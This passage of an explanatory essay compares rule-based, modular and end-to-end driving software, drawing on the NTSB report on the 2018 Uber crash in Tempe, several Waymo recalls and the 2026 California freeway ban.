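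However, the rules no longer explain what the agent does. A log of this step would show that a monkey was close and that the network therefore had most of the control, but not why the network selected the punch action. BlendRL can produce a map of the pixels that influenced the network most, but such maps failed to reveal the Pong shortcut. The blender gives control to the network when an enemy or a coconut is near, so the agent's actions are hardest to understand when it is in danger.

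The side channel also makes editing a rule less effective. If an engineer changes the rules so that they never choose "up" near a monkey, the network can still choose it.

A delivery vehicle with a purely symbolic policy and no proposition for a police officer has the same gap, so it drives on at a green light even if an officer holds up a hand. A network with access to the camera image could learn to stop, but it could also learn to follow the car in the next lane through a red light. An engineer couldn't tell from the vehicle's rules which of these it had learned.

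The solution that keeps the policy most readable is to add the missing proposition by training a detector on labelled images of officers. This works only for gaps someone has noticed. For the others, a designer could let the network stop the vehicle but never start it, so that the written rules still determine when it may enter the junction. The vehicle would then sometimes brake for reasons that don't appear in its rules.

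## What do accidents with driverless cars show about the split?

Most of the experiments so far took place in games and simulators, where a wrong symbol lowers a score. The most detailed record of a staged system failing on public roads comes from Tempe, Arizona. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a car Uber was testing hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk.

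The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its final report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and the companion *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the software.

### What the software did with an object

The car, a modified Volvo, detected objects with cameras, radar and a laser scanner (lidar). Its software put each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class:

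- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane generally had the goal of continuing along that lane.
- An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.

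### The last 5.6 seconds

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later rows) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
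| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software held off braking for one second. At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The human operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed from 45 mph only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

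She was walking steadily from left to right the whole time. At 1.5 metres per second, a person covers 4.5 metres in three seconds, more than the width of a lane, but only 15 centimetres in the tenth of a second between the first "bicycle" reading and the next prediction. After each change of class, the software presumably had too little movement data to show that she was crossing, so it based its prediction on the goal for the new class.

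The delivery vehicle's state machine could keep a false reading for a whole trip, whereas Uber's tracker discarded correct positions.

The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car at this speed needs roughly 42 metres to stop. The recorded speeds imply that the car was still that far away about 2.2 seconds before impact. By then it had been detecting her for more than three seconds, and braking at any point in that time could have stopped it without an emergency manoeuvre.

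### Perception, rules and the link between them

Perception failed first. The software kept changing its classification of the woman and never classified her as a pedestrian. The classifier was probably a trained network, as is usual in driverless cars, though the NTSB doesn't specify which parts Uber trained.

The assumptions about goals look like hand-written logic. The investigators wrote in the companion document that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report is less absolute, because the software could have assigned a crossing path to a person it consistently recognised as a pedestrian. But it assigned a bicycle the goal of riding along the road even when the bicycle was crossing at a right angle. This resembles the missing-symbol problem, because the software had a category for bicycles but no goal for a bicycle crossing the road.

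People chose the braking rules. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required more than the permitted braking or jerk. It then waited one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If the permitted braking could then prevent the collision, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

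Uber told the investigators that it had added the pause because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to. The pause was a rule that engineers wrote to protect the car from unreliable perception, and in Tempe it took effect just when perception finally placed the woman in the car's path.

A rough calculation suggests that removing the pause alone would have done little to prevent her death. The car was about 22 metres from her when the pause began. If it had started braking then, within its old jerk limit, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

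The fault that caused the longest delay, dropping the object's history, lay in the connection between perception and prediction. When a classifier switches between "vehicle" and "bicycle" at 100 metres, both labels still indicate that something is in the road. The switching became dangerous because the next stage treated each new label as a new object. Testing either part alone could have missed this problem, since a classifier test would have counted only wrong labels and a path predictor test might have used steady ones.

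Uber's new software fixed all of these problems by keeping an object's earlier positions when its class changed, dropping the pause before braking and allowing hard braking to soften a crash. Uber replayed the sensor data through a version from September 2018 and reported that it recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Because that version also classified her correctly, the replay can't show whether keeping the history would have been enough.

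### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's inattention, not any of these software faults, as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone instead of monitoring the road and the driving system, and she looked down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

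The NTSB also listed contributing factors. Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB blamed all three on an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the woman's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

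Some of the findings concern safeguards that Uber had removed or seldom used. The company had cut the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely checked its video of them. It also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. The Volvo system was the nearest thing the car had to a shield with separate sensors. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left the Volvo system on.

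Uber's engineers relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, so the written braking rules were safe only if the operator was watching the road. The company hardly measured whether operators were paying attention.

### Three recalls at Waymo

Waymo is a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet. When it finds a safety defect, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and usually fixes the defect with new software. These reports are the company's own accounts. Waymo left the field for the cause blank in all three reports discussed here, so what is known comes from its descriptions of the defects and remedies.

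The first, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), concerns 3,067 vehicles that could stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo's software had long included features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus it had stopped for, and the car moved out of the way.

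Waymo counted 12 citations and no collisions. NHTSA had already opened an investigation in October, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after media reports. Waymo's engineers found the problem that month. The software had treated clearing the way as more important than staying stopped for a bus, and the fix changed that.

As in Tempe, the problem involved the connection between parts of the system. The feature for priority vehicles began causing this behaviour only when the predictions it relied on changed. Waymo doesn't say whether the feature was a written rule or whether the new prediction method was a trained network.

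In the second case, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The fault lay in the response, so it isn't clear that better detection would have helped. Waymo hasn't disclosed whether the response came from a written threshold or from a network trained on recorded driving. Its interim remedy, for 3,791 vehicles, didn't depend on which it was, because it used maps and weather limits to keep the cars away from fast roads that might flood.

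The third recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the defect to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

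That "and/or" leaves unclear whether perception, the choice of action or both failed on 18 May. The remedy addressed both by improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them higher priority. It also made the car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in one, a conservative default of the kind described for shields. By 29 June every driverless vehicle had the new software.

### The freeway restriction

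It wasn't enough. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, that was closed for construction. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson who said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. The spokesperson stressed that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May events.

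Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five of the operating areas, out of 13, where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its spokesperson said that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV wants evidence that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

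In these statements, neither the company nor the regulator gave a technical cause for the November incidents. The cars may have failed to recognise the closure, or recognised it but given something else higher priority. The cause is just as unclear for the traffic break. A car with no symbol for "police are holding back traffic" would treat the patrol cars as slow vehicles to overtake, much as the delivery vehicle would ignore an officer's raised hand. But a car that recognised the traffic break and had the wrong priorities could look the same on video.

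### A good average and a repeated mistake

Waymo's crash record is much better than these incidents might suggest. The company says its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It puts the reduction at 82%, as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Waymo made this comparison itself, and Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, cautions that the results depend on the method.

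An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, the rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

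These figures compare a whole system with people, so they don't show how much any one part contributed. They also leave out most of the events behind the recalls. The crash count doesn't include a car that drives through a closed lane and hits nobody, or one that passes a school bus before a child steps out. A system can therefore have an excellent injury rate while a particular fault goes uncorrected.

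Cars in a fleet also share mistakes because they run the same software, which is why seven of them entered construction lanes on the same day in May. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly. One update can repair every car, but the November incidents show that a repair may cover only some of the situations that trigger a fault.

Some crashes fit neither pattern. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit the child, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. An object list cannot include a child whom no sensor can yet detect. Safety in such a case depends on how the system chooses its speed, and whether that speed is low enough for a street with a school, a crossing guard and parked cars.

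### One network or several modules?

Uber's 2018 system was modular, meaning it was built in stages. In an end-to-end system, training jointly adjusts everything between the sensors and the driving path. The two designs have become more similar since then, and they now overlap a good deal despite their different labels.

Tesla has gone furthest towards a single network among the large carmakers. In 2024, it released a version of its driver-assistance software and said that one network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Waymo described a mixed design in December 2025. Its main model trains end to end and passes learned numbers between its components, but it also produces explicit objects and road features, and a separate onboard layer checks the paths it proposes. The recall reports fit that description because they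 mention recognising construction zones, predicting other road users and ranking hazards, but any of those functions could be learned.

Supporters of end-to-end training argue that people can't define a good boundary between perception and planning. In 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI, gave the example of birds on a road. Some want to cross and others mean to stay, and a list of positions and classes doesn't capture the difference. The Tempe crash is good evidence for this argument. The lidar measured the woman's position repeatedly, and the interface discarded the sequence because a label had changed. A network trained on the whole task would have had no hand-written rule telling it to do that, although it could have learned something equally bad from data in which people rarely cross in the middle of a block.

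However, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driving systems, argued in 2016 that training everything together can require exponentially more examples than training meaningful components separately. For example, if a crash requires two independent components to fail at once, and each fails once in 1,000 trips, engineers can measure each rate with several thousand trips. They would need millions to measure the combined rate of one in a million directly. The argument assumes that components fail independently, but those in the Tempe car did not, because every later stage relied on the same unstable classification.

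The stronger argument for modules is that their readable stages made it possible to identify what to repair. After the crash, investigators could list each class the system had assigned and each path it had predicted to a tenth of a second, find the rule that discarded the history and get it changed. Waymo's engineers likewise took only weeks to trace the school bus fault to an interaction between two named functions. The readable stages didn't prevent either fault. Engineers can train an end-to-end network to output an object list too, but if that list read "bicycle, standing still" just before a crash, they would still have to test whether the network's path had depended on the list.

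Public data can't yet show which design is safer. Tesla and Waymo also differ in their sensors, where they drive and how often a person supervises, so a difference in their crash rates could have several explanations.
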